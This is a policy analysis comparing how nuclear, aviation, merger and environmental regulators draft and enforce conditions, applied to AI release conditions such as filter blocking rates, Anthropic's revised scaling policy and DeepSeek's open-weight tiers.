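The package was apparently still a proposal in October, when the NRC called a different rule its first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* also reports that the agency has been losing staff. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that it had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". Letting operators do more of the evaluation saves reviewers' time, but it takes an experienced inspector to notice that an evaluation is wrong.

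### A British licence condition in two steps

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must attach to each nuclear site licence the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and it can vary or revoke them at any time. Licences typically have 36 standard conditions, according to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026). Most set a goal and leave the operator to write the procedures, called "arrangements", that will achieve it. The operator decides what the arrangements contain because it remains responsible for safety, according to an ONR inspection guide. Breaching a condition is a criminal offence, according to *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions*, a document from the previous regulator, HSE.

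One example is Condition 23, on operating rules, in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). For any operation that may affect safety, the operator must produce an adequate safety case that identifies the necessary conditions and limits. These are the operating rules, and the operator must obey them at all times. ONR's text contains no temperatures, pressures or other figures.

The operator supplies those in the second step. Suppose it stores used fuel under water. Its safety case shows that 3 metres of water above the fuel will protect the workers, and it sets an operating rule of 3.5 metres to leave a margin (both figures are invented). ONR can tell the operator to put the rule to its nuclear safety committee, which must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the operation. ONR can also require the operator to submit the rule for approval. Once ONR has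 approved it, the operator can't change it without ONR's agreement. If ONR doesn't require approval, the operator can revise the rule through its own procedures.

ONR's standard text has no measure and no figure, so it would fail the first section's test of a complete condition. The operator's rule supplies both. With this arrangement, ONR doesn't have to write thousands of limits and can concentrate on the few that matter most. Its main weakness is the word "adequate". The licence doesn't specify whether half a metre is enough, and someone who read only the licence wouldn't know that the margin existed.

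Condition 22, on modifications, lets the operator draft more of the rules than the American regulation does. The operator writes its own scheme for classifying changes by their importance to safety, whereas section 50.59 gives every American operator the same eight tests. ONR can compensate by approving the scheme or by requiring the operator to get ONR's consent before moving from one stage of a change to the next.

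ONR uses similar hold points during construction. It can grant a licence before the operator has written all its arrangements, then refuse consent for a later stage until those arrangements are good enough. The regulator therefore keeps a veto after granting the licence. The FDA had no equivalent for Makena, which stayed on sale while the agency and the company argued. ONR expects to revise its licensing process, though, because a government task force recommended wide-ranging reforms in November 2025.

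### Special conditions for new aircraft features

If a new airliner has a novel or unusual feature that the standard code doesn't adequately cover, the FAA prescribes special conditions under section 21.16 of its regulations. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to the code's. The manufacturer describes the feature and can argue about the terms, but the FAA writes the text and usually publishes a draft for comment.

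In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries of Boeing's 787, because the existing rules were written for older types of battery. One of the nine requirements was that the design must preclude "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Others covered toxic gases, corrosive leaks, charging and warnings to the crew. The FAA stated what the batteries must not do and left Boeing to design them and propose tests to show compliance.

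In January 2013, batteries on two 787s overheated within ten days of each other, and one caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston. The FAA grounded American 787s, and other regulators followed. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Boston fire and found that a short circuit in one cell had probably spread to the others. Boeing had expected a cell to vent smoke or fluid about once in 10 million flight hours. The 787s had flown fewer than 52,000 hours in total, so the observed rate was roughly one event per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the estimate. Two events are too few to give a precise rate, but they show that the estimate was far too low.

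The FAA's condition prohibited almost exactly what happened, but the evidence of compliance was flawed. Boeing had assumed that a short circuit would stay within one cell, and its tests hadn't shown otherwise. The board blamed Boeing for failing to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA for failing to notice. It also recommended that the FAA consult panels of independent experts on new technology. A regulator that writes the required result but leaves the test to the manufacturer has drafted only part of the condition, and in this case the test was the more important part.

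Boeing's employees also do much of the checking. The law lets the FAA delegate work to qualified people outside the agency, and since 2009 Boeing has had an organisation designation authorisation, which lets a unit of its employees act for the FAA, for example by finding that a component meets a requirement. Boeing pays these employees, and before 2022 it could appoint them without the FAA approving each one.

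### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but during development extended it to lower speeds and raised the maximum tail movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

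Boeing wrote the safety assessments, as manufacturers normally do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents submitted to the FAA. Boeing had not updated them to reflect the changes. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing had given information about it in fragments to groups that weren't in contact with one another. The panel believed that the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded an issue paper if they had fully understood the system. An issue paper is the document in which the FAA and a manufacturer settle how to deal with an unusual feature.

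The panel objected that the FAA had delegated a large share of the approvals while knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. It did not object to extensive delegation in itself. The responsible FAA office had about 45 people to oversee some 1,500 in Boeing's unit. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA.

The House transportation committee (2020) reached harsher conclusions in a report by its Democratic majority's staff. It found that Boeing employees had discussed in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, and had planned to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to represent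 the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements.

The committee also criticised the FAA's own decisions. FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists in a dispute over how well the MAX's rudder cables were protected from engine debris, which shows that a reviewer with all the information can still accept inadequate safeguards.

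The MCAS case is strong evidence about disclosure and checking. The people who had to judge the system lacked current information about it, and many of those who had the information worked for the applicant. The case is much weaker evidence about who should draft conditions. The FAA had the power to write a special condition for MCAS, but it can use that power only for a feature it recognises as novel. Nobody can tell whether a condition written by the FAA would have prevented the crashes. One of Boeing's mistaken assumptions, that pilots would respond within about four seconds, was consistent with FAA guidance, so the agency might well have written it into a condition.

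Because the Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s aircraft, Boeing could ask for exceptions from newer requirements, and the FAA excused it from parts of a modern rule on cockpit warnings. An applicant can sometimes gain as much by influencing which rules apply as by writing new ones.

### The 2020 reform and its implementation

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which left manufacturers to write their own safety assessments but changed what they must disclose and who checks the riskiest parts. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information and keep it up to date, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA can't delegate the review of certain critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve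 new members of the manufacturer's unit that does delegated work, and the law prohibits interference with that work.

The law also barred the FAA from approving new airliners without modern crew alerts after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX missed the deadline. Congress in effect wrote a conditional approval itself by exempting them on condition that Boeing fit other safety improvements, including to MAX aircraft already in service.

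Implementation of the law has been slow. In February 2024 an expert panel it required reported that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation against employees who raised concerns. The FAA issued a rule in April 2024 giving aircraft manufacturers about three years to adopt formal safety management systems, and a new rule on safety assessments that August. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. Four months later it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the FAA had taken over in 2019 and 2022 respectively. These certificates confirm that an aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, so the decision doesn't show that the FAA trusts Boeing more with design.

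### What these sectors have and AI lacks

Engineers in both sectors know what counts as a failure. A reactor fails if radioactivity gets past its barriers, and engineers can measure the temperatures and pressures that threaten those barriers. Airliner designers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. Boeing misjudged the failure rate of the 787's batteries by a factor of hundreds, but the mistake showed up in the flight records. If an AI developer made a similar estimate for a catastrophe, there would be no agreed way to count the failures or the hours of exposure.

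Aircraft and reactor designs also change slowly. The first 737 entered service in 1968 and the MAX in 2017, and an American reactor's first licence can run for 40 years. A regulator that spends three years on a condition can therefore use it for decades. Developers release new frontier AI models every few months, so a condition that took three years might be obsolete before it took effect. This favours standard conditions that specify a result over ones that prescribe a design.

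The nuclear owners' groups could draft a common text because their members ran similar reactors and seldom competed for the same customers. AI developers compete directly and keep their designs secret. They may still be able to agree on how to test a safeguard, as Anthropic and its partners are trying to do with their scale for jailbreaks, but they are less likely to share details of the underlying systems.

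Section 50.59 would be the hardest of these rules to copy. Four of its eight tests compare a change's risks with those of accidents or malfunctions the operator has already analysed, and two check whether the change makes a new kind possible. A substantially more capable AI model would almost always fail those two, so its developer would need approval. Smaller updates might pass, but only if the developer had first written a reasonably complete list of ways the original system could cause harm, and a reviewer had accepted it.

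## What do merger control and environmental permits show?

Aviation and nuclear regulators often learn only after an accident that a condition was badly written. Competition authorities have reviewed large samples of old conditions to see whether they worked, and Australia's national auditor has examined how well officials wrote conditions for mines, roads and similar projects. Companies write the first draft of the conditions in EU merger control, while officials write it for Australian environmental permits.

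### How companies offer commitments in EU merger cases

Companies planning a large merger that affects the EU need clearance from the European Commission. If the Commission thinks the merger would significantly reduce competition, the companies may offer commitments, such as selling a subsidiary. From 1990 to 2004 the Commission made 2,469 final merger decisions, and in 190 of them, about 8 per cent, it cleared the merger on the basis of commitments.

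The European Commission's *Commission notice on remedies acceptable under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008) explains that under EU merger law, the Commission must show the harm to competition and describe its concerns to the companies, which then propose a solution. The Commission can attach conditions to a clearance only on the basis of their proposal. If the proposal is inadequate, its only option is to prohibit the merger. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission more power, allowing it to request its own measures as well as accept a developer's commitments.

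In the bargaining models, a company that drafts under these rules would offer the least the Commission will accept. But the Commission can accept only commitments that remove its competition concerns entirely, so its minimum should be high. It also comments on a proposal before deciding, so the company can improve it. An official who says that a proposed sale of assets won't work without a particular factory has in effect drafted part of the remedy. Deadlines discourage a company from starting too low, because it must offer commitments within 20 working days of notifying the merger in a first-phase review, or within 65 working days of the start of an in-depth review.

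Before deciding, the Commission usually runs a market test. It sends a version of the commitments with trade secrets removed to customers, suppliers and competitors, and asks whether they would work. Customers may know that they would never buy from the subsidiary without the parent company's repair service. Competitors know the industry too, but one that hopes to buy the subsidiary has a reason to call the package too small. The Commission therefore learns more from respondents' reasons than from how many approve. A reviewer of AI systems could run a similar test by showing a draft limit on users to security researchers and business customers.

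### Conditions, obligations and monitoring trustees

EU merger decisions distinguish conditions, in a narrow sense, from obligations. A condition is the change in the market, such as the sale of the subsidiary. An obligation is a step towards that change, such as appointing somebody to carry out the sale. If the companies breach an obligation, the Commission may revoke the clearance and fine them. If they breach a condition, the clearance no longer applies, and the Commission may fine them and order them to undo the merger. In an AI approval, the filter's blocking rate could be a condition and delivering test records an obligation, so late records wouldn't by themselves end the approval.

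A monitoring trustee, often an accounting or consulting firm, checks whether the companies keep their commitments. Under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1033/2008*, the companies pay the trustee, but the European Commission supervises its work. Either the companies appoint a trustee the Commission has approved, or the Commission appoints one itself. This removes much of the conflict of interest that arises when a company both pays and chooses its reviewer.

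Trustees have had a mixed record. In *Merger Remedies Study*, a review by Commission staff, Kopke, Kraak and colleagues (2005) judged that the trustee had performed inadequately in 18 of the 36 cases they had enough information to assess. Companies typically had six months to sell a business, but in 18 per cent of the divestitures with a trustee, the trustee arrived more than two months after the decision. By then a seller could have neglected the business or misrepresented it to buyers. The commitments rarely specified what the trustee should do while the seller separated the business from the rest of the company. One trustee had contact only with the sellers' lawyer.

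### The Commission's 2005 study

Kopke and colleagues analysed 96 remedies from 40 merger decisions, which were 44 per cent of all the decisions with remedies between 1996 and 2000. They interviewed 145 people, mostly buyers, sellers and trustees. They called the sale of a business effective if the business was still a viable and effective competitor three to five years later. They left 11 remedies unrated because later market events had made them unnecessary.

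| Type of remedy | Rated | Effective | Partially effective | Ineffective | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or long-term licence of a business | 64 | 36 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Exit from a joint venture | 13 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Access for competitors, for example to a network or technology | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 85 | 49 | 20 | 6 | 10 |

Exits from joint ventures did best, probably because the buyer was often the other partner and already knew the business. Access remedies did worst, but there were only five cases, too few to give a reliable rate.

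Whether these remedies look successful depends heavily on the measure used. Of the 84 businesses that companies had to sell or leave, 94 per cent were still operating three to five years later, and 88 per cent of the buyers who answered the question would have bought again. But 48 per cent of the 56 businesses with market-share data had lost share or disappeared. A buyer that paid very little may be happy with a business that barely competes. If the parties don't choose the measure in advance, each can later pick the figure that suits it.

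The most common fault was that the business on offer was too narrow. Kopke and colleagues found serious problems of this kind in 79 per cent of the 84 divestitures. The companies and the Commission solved many of them later, but all 21 divestitures rated ineffective or partially effective still had such a problem.

In one case, the merging companies sold machines and the supplies used in them. They offered to divest the smaller of their overlapping businesses, along with one of the two kinds of supplies its customers wanted. The buyer also needed the second kind, so the seller could worsen the buyer's terms. Within two years the business lost almost 30 per cent of its turnover, although its customers were satisfied. More than five years after the decision, the buyer still depended on the seller. The trustee called what the companies had sold "a financial structure rather than a business".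 The companies seem to have known that it was unattractive, because the conditions they drafted let them sell it country by country if nobody wanted the whole.

The companies had to define what they would sell, but they didn't have to disclose what they were keeping that the sold business would still need. In response, the Commission's 2008 rules require companies to describe how the business currently operates, so that officials can compare it with the package on offer. The companies still write the first draft, but officials are more likely to notice if something is left out. The American rule that ties a reactor's operating limits to its safety analysis works similarly.

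The study has several weaknesses. Commission staff judged the Commission's own decisions and showed their findings to the officials who had handled the cases. They interviewed customers and competitors in only a few cases and did not fully reinvestigate the markets. In one energy market, they couldn't separate the remedy's effect from the effect of a liberalisation that began shortly before it. Because the public version hides the names of the companies, outsiders can't easily check the ratings. Kopke and colleagues call their statistics mainly indicative.

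### The American study

The US Federal Trade Commission takes a more active part in the drafting. It negotiates the text of an order with the companies and usually publishes it for comment. If the companies don't agree, the FTC has to ask a court to stop the merger, so its threat of refusal is weaker than the European Commission's.

The FTC (2017) reviewed its 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012. For 50 of them, it interviewed buyers, merging companies, competitors and customers, and collected sales data. It counted a remedy as a success if competition stayed at or returned to its earlier level. By that measure, more than 80 per cent of the 50 orders succeeded. All the sales of complete, ongoing businesses succeeded, compared with about 70 per cent of the sales of selected assets, such as a single factory or product line. The FTC used questionnaires for another 15 orders, mostly on local businesses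 such as supermarkets and funeral homes, and relied largely on existing information for the remaining 24, which concerned medicines.

The American success rate looks better than the European one, but the two agencies chose different cases and defined success differently. The FTC was also assessing its own work, and interviews and sales figures can't show what prices would have been without the merger. The economist John Kwoka had compiled studies of prices after American mergers and found that prices often rose even when the authorities had required a remedy. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, replied that his sample was small and unrepresentative.

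Even the sale of working shops can fail if the buyer is unsuitable. In 2015 the FTC let two supermarket chains, Albertsons and Safeway, merge on condition that they sold 168 stores. Haggen, a chain with 18 stores, bought 146 of them and filed for bankruptcy within months. The sellers had made the required sale, but in many towns the new competitor soon disappeared.

### Environmental permits in Canada

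The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada assesses large projects such as mines and dams. It drafts conditions and publishes them for comment, usually for 30 days. The project's owner, Indigenous communities, local residents and other government departments can all comment. The environment minister then issues the binding version, and anybody can compare it with the draft to see what changed. The owner usually still writes the detailed monitoring plans that the conditions require.

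Under the Building Canada Act, a federal law passed in June 2025, the government can list a project as being in the national interest. Once a project is listed, the law treats the federal findings it needs as already made in its favour. A minister then issues a document that contains the conditions and serves as the permit. The owner has to wait for that document, but the officials who write the conditions can no longer easily threaten to refuse the project.

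### Environmental permits in Australia

Under Australia's national environment law of 1999, the environment minister or a senior official decides whether a project that threatens protected species or places may go ahead. The department writes the conditions and asks the applicant to comment on the proposed decision. As in Canada, a condition often requires the applicant to write a management plan and submit it for approval.

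The Australian National Audit Office examined this system in June 2020 and concluded that the department did not administer it effectively. Of the approvals it examined, 79 per cent contained conditions that did not comply with the department's own guidance or had "clerical or administrative errors". The auditors found that these defects made it harder to monitor the conditions or achieve their purpose. The department's files also didn't show that the conditions matched the risk to the environment.

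The 79 per cent is a share of approvals, not of conditions. Suppose each approval has 15 conditions and each condition independently has a 10 per cent chance of containing a defect. About 79 per cent of approvals will then have at least one defective condition, even though 90 per cent of conditions are sound. The real share of defective conditions could be higher or lower. Some defects, such as a wrong date, are also less serious than others, such as a missing limit.

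The department had problems besides drafting. In 2018–19 it made only 5 per cent of its key decisions on time. An earlier audit, in 2014, had found that it was generally passive in monitoring whether companies obeyed their conditions, so officials had few chances to find out which wording didn't work.

A well-monitored measure can still fail. When a road agency cleared old trees with hollows for a highway in New South Wales, it put up nest boxes for three threatened species. Ecologists led by David Lindenmayer followed 324 boxes over four years. Counting the boxes would have shown full compliance, but two of the species hardly ever used the boxes and the third, the superb parrot, never did.

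An independent review by Graeme Samuel, also in 2020, called for legally enforceable national standards and stronger enforcement. In November 2025 Parliament passed reforms that allow for such standards, raise penalties and create a national environmental protection agency. Another audit of recent approvals is needed to show whether officials now write better conditions.

### Six tests from English planning law

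Local councils in England write the conditions they attach to planning permission for new buildings. National policy says a condition must be necessary, relevant to planning, relevant to the development, enforceable, precise, and reasonable in all other respects. These tests don't depend on who wrote the text, so a reviewer could also apply them to a developer's draft. Here they are applied to the invented AI condition, under which a filter must block 98 per cent of a hidden set of dangerous requests:

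| Test | The filter condition |
|---|---|
| Necessary | Passes if the reviewer would otherwise refuse release. Fails if the model couldn't give dangerous help even without a filter. |
| Relevant to planning (here, to AI safety) | The blocking rate passes. The cap on wrongly blocked harmless requests mainly protects customers, so the reviewer needs a legal mandate that covers usefulness as well as safety. |
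| Relevant to the development (here, to the model under review) | Passes, because it doesn't cover the developer's other products. |
| Enforceable | Passes if the institute can test the system that the public uses. |
| Precise | The figures pass. "Dangerous" is too vague, because only the hidden test set defines it. |
| Reasonable in all other respects | Doubtful, because chance alone could end the approval of a filter that meets the standard. |

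The reviewer could make the condition more precise by publishing categories of dangerous requests with a few examples, while keeping the test set secret. The condition also requires a new test before "any change", so the reviewer could exempt trivial software changes.

The last problem is that a filter whose true blocking rate is exactly 98 per cent fails both the test and the repeat 30 days later about 21 per cent of the time, if the institute draws a fresh set for each. With four scheduled tests, it has roughly a 61 per cent chance of losing its approval within a year. Setting the pass mark slightly lower would prevent most of these losses.

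English law also gives the applicant some control over the wording. The council writes the conditions, but since 2018 it has generally had to show the applicant a draft of any condition that the applicant must meet before starting work, and get written agreement to it. If the applicant objects, the council can change the condition, drop it or refuse permission.

None of the six tests asks whether a condition will achieve its purpose. A condition requiring 324 nest boxes could pass them all.

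### Authorship, type of remedy and checking

No study discussed here isolates the effect of who writes the first draft. That would require comparing similar cases in which different sides wrote it. In the Commission's 2005 study, the companies offered all 96 remedies, and in the Australian audit, the department wrote the conditions.

Both reviews happened to produce a figure of 79 per cent, but the two figures aren't comparable. Kopke and colleagues counted serious problems with the scope of a sale, while the Australian auditors also counted clerical errors. The figures show that companies and officials both often write defective first drafts, but not that they draft equally badly.

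Britain's former Competition Commission chose remedies itself after in-depth merger investigations. Its *Understanding past merger remedies* describes case studies of whether those remedies had worked as expected and, if not, why. Such studies can show why a remedy failed, but not whether one written by the companies would have worked better.

A newer evaluation comes closer to a comparison, though it covers EU antitrust cases, which concern companies' conduct, not mergers. In these cases, the Commission can impose remedies in a prohibition decision or make a company's own commitments binding (*Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*). The study covers 108 decisions from 2003 to 2022 and examines 12 in depth (Kar, Dewald and Noelanders, *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies*, 2025). Simmons & Simmons' *EC study advocates for faster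 and more efficient EU antitrust remedies* (2025) reports that companies fully implemented most remedies but fewer than half were effective.

Even so, a difference in results between the two kinds of decision wouldn't show the effect of who drafted the remedy. Companies may offer commitments mainly in cases that are easier to solve. The 12 cases also aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose them for their significance and variety, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix?*. They judged each remedy against the aim stated in the decision, and Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* points out that a remedy meant only to stop the offending conduct succeeds as soon as the company carries it out. A modest aim is easier to achieve, whoever writes the remedy. A prohibition decision can also leave much of the drafting to the company.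 In 2017, for example, the Commission ordered Google to treat rival shopping services equally in its search results but let Google decide how.

The evidence on the type of remedy is stronger. The FTC found that selling a complete business worked better than selling selected assets, and the 2005 study also found problems with narrow packages. The European Commission prefers sales to promises about future conduct, partly because a completed sale needs no further monitoring. *Behavioral remedies remain out of fashion at EU merger watchdog* (Boyce, 2025) reports that all nine mergers the Commission cleared with commitments in 2025 involved sales.

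The effect of checking is harder to measure because difficult cases get more checking. In the 2005 study, about 62 per cent of remedies from short first-phase reviews were effective, compared with 50 per cent of those from in-depth reviews. The in-depth cases were probably more complex, so the gap doesn't show that investigation makes remedies less effective. Individual failures provide better evidence, because in them a late or poorly briefed trustee could not correct what the seller had already done.

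In AI, the closest equivalent to a completed sale is a lasting change made before release, such as training a model without data that would teach it a dangerous skill. A filter is more like a promise to give competitors access to a network, because somebody has to keep checking it as long as people use the model.

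## How binding are the conditions, and what happens when they are broken?

A filter that needs constant checking protects people only if a failed check has consequences, and those depend on the legal form of the condition. A company that breaks a commitment about its filter may face no penalty if the commitment is in a private policy, but may lose the right to sell the product if it is a term of a licence.

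### Five degrees of legal force

| Form, from weakest to strongest | Who can enforce it | Who must prove what | How the text can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private policy | The company's managers | Nobody has to prove anything to an outsider | The company rewrites it |
| Public promise | Customers, staff and critics, through publicity; a consumer-protection agency if the promise misled customers | The critic or agency must show that the company didn't do what it promised | The company rewrites it in public |
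| Contract or settlement | The other party | That party must prove the breach and, to win damages, usually its loss | Both parties agree |
| Licence condition with penalties | The regulator, usually subject to appeal | The regulator must prove the breach | The regulator amends it by a set procedure |
| Approval that lapses | Nobody needs to act, because the permission ends on a set date | The developer must prove that it complies | The reviewer revises it at renewal |

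A statute can turn a public promise into something closer to a licence condition, as California's SB 53 does with safety frameworks. But companies can still leave some promises out of those frameworks. Anthropic, for example, covers its duties under such laws in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy presumably carries no penalty.

The hypothetical filter condition allows 40 misses in 2,000 dangerous requests. Suppose an update to the filter raises the misses to 60. Under a private policy, the company's own testers find the problem, and a manager can repair the filter, restrict access or lower the required rate from 98 to 97 per cent. Outsiders will probably never know. If the company has published the condition, they can at least see whether the required rate has changed, but they still depend on the company to report the failed test.

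Suppose a bank buys access to an AI model under a contract that includes a safety condition. If the bank learns that the developer has broken the condition, it can cancel the contract or claim damages. But a hospital hit by a cyberattack carried out with the model's help usually can't sue under that contract, because it isn't a party to it. This is a serious weakness of contracts as a safety tool, since most victims of misuse have no contract with the developer.

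Under a licence, the testing institute finds the 60 misses and tells the regulator. The developer then has 24 hours to restrict access to vetted customers or face a penalty. It can appeal, so the licence should specify whether the restriction applies during the appeal. If the approval instead lapses every 90 days, the regulator doesn't have to start a case, because the developer must produce a passing result by the deadline or stop selling.

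The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the condition referred to the filter's true blocking rate instead of its test score, and whoever had the burden had to prove its case with 95 per cent confidence. A regulator would need at least 52 misses in 2,000 to prove that the true rate was below 98 per cent, and a developer would need 29 or fewer to prove that it was above. With 30 to 51 misses, the side with the burden would lose. The invented condition avoids this dispute by making the test score the requirement.

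### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Conditions that developers write for themselves are mostly private policies or public promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated in December, compared the published safety policies of 12 companies. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All 12 provided for later updates.

According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fall behind. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following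 them unilaterally".

The company still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern what it calls highly capable models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
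- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If even one close competitor is careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change when it announced the new version. First, the old capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, political support for safety rules had weakened. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could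 have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw a broken promise, thezvi reports, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that the old policy was clearly unconditional, and that if Anthropic had always meant to pause only when others did, it could have written that. Firstpost cites a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. That statement supports the critics' suspicion that commercial pressure played a part.

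Anthropic changed the policy openly and gave its reasons. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, had not yet arisen. It therefore dropped the pledge before it had been constrained much by it, and nobody can know whether the company would have kept its word under pressure. Outsiders had no way to stop the change. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors.

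According to Anthropic's version history (2026), amendments in April gave the trust more power over outside reviews and clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. By 8 July, when version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect, the text had changed four times in less than five months.

Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). A developer may therefore slow down even when no rule requires it. But if Anthropic had kept to its original schedule, its critics could not have cited a broken rule.

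### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for letting anybody download its models, published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. It describes the policy as an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with those of its competitors, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains:

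| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | After further risk analysis and safeguards, with approval from an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Only if the analysis finds a sufficient margin of safety, with a written internal record and the committee's approval |

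凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website doesn't include permission to publish its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) adds that the company did not name any model it would withhold.

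DeepSeek says it wants to manage these risks while keeping the benefits it sees in open weights for research, transparency and society's defences against attack. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly follow their own rules when safety conflicts with profit. The committee offers little reassurance, because DeepSeek draws its members from its own management, product and other teams and invites outside experts only when it thinks they are necessary.

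The limits are also hard to define precisely. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report. The report also cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only about 31 of them (3.6 per cent). Some of the others may have been minor variants, but DeepSeek is still promising more than Chinese developers usually have.

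Because the tiers depend on competitors' models, the condition can become looser without any change to the text. Suppose a DeepSeek model is in tier L2 because it scores 70 on a test of hacking ability, while the strongest open-weight model scores 65 and the frontier is at 80. If a competitor then publishes weights that score 75, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. The reasoning is that attackers could already use the stronger model. But if several companies follow this rule, each release makes the next one easier, even if all the models are dangerous.

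### Why threats to revoke an approval are often not credible

Developers can reasonably doubt that a reviewer will ever use its strongest sanction, withdrawing the approval. By the time a breach comes to light, hospitals, banks and software companies may rely on the model. Withdrawal would harm them immediately, and they would know the reviewer was responsible. The people it saved from an attack would never know, so they would give the reviewer no credit.

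Suppose, with invented figures, that a faulty filter adds 20 million dollars a month to the expected harm from cyberattacks, while shutting down the model would cost its users 200 million dollars a month. Even a reviewer who cares only about the public would leave the model running during the repair. The developer can predict this, so the threat of revoking approval gives it little reason to hurry. It can also make revocation more expensive by signing up customers as fast as possible.

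The US government forced Fable 5 off the market, but only three days after launch, when few customers could have come to depend on it. Users could also turn to Anthropic's older models. The government has reserved the right to reimpose its controls, but doing so after a year of sales would be much more disruptive.

A reviewer that deals with several developers may revoke one developer's approval to convince the others that it will enforce its conditions, even if revoking leaves the reviewer worse off in that case. This works best if that developer's product is easy to replace.

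### Fines, user limits and expiry

A milder sanction is a more credible threat because the reviewer can realistically impose it. In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of sanctions, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and warnings and moves up to fines, suspension and then revocation if the company doesn't cooperate.

Fines leave the product available, but a company can choose to pay them and continue the breach. Suppose a looser filter than the conditions allow brings in 300,000 dollars a day in extra sales. If a court treats the whole breach as one violation and fines the company 1 million dollars, the breach becomes profitable on the fourth day. If the court fines it 1 million dollars for each day, the breach loses money when detection is certain, but the company still gains if it expects to be fined for fewer than 30 per cent of the days. Inspections may therefore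 deter more breaches than a higher maximum fine.

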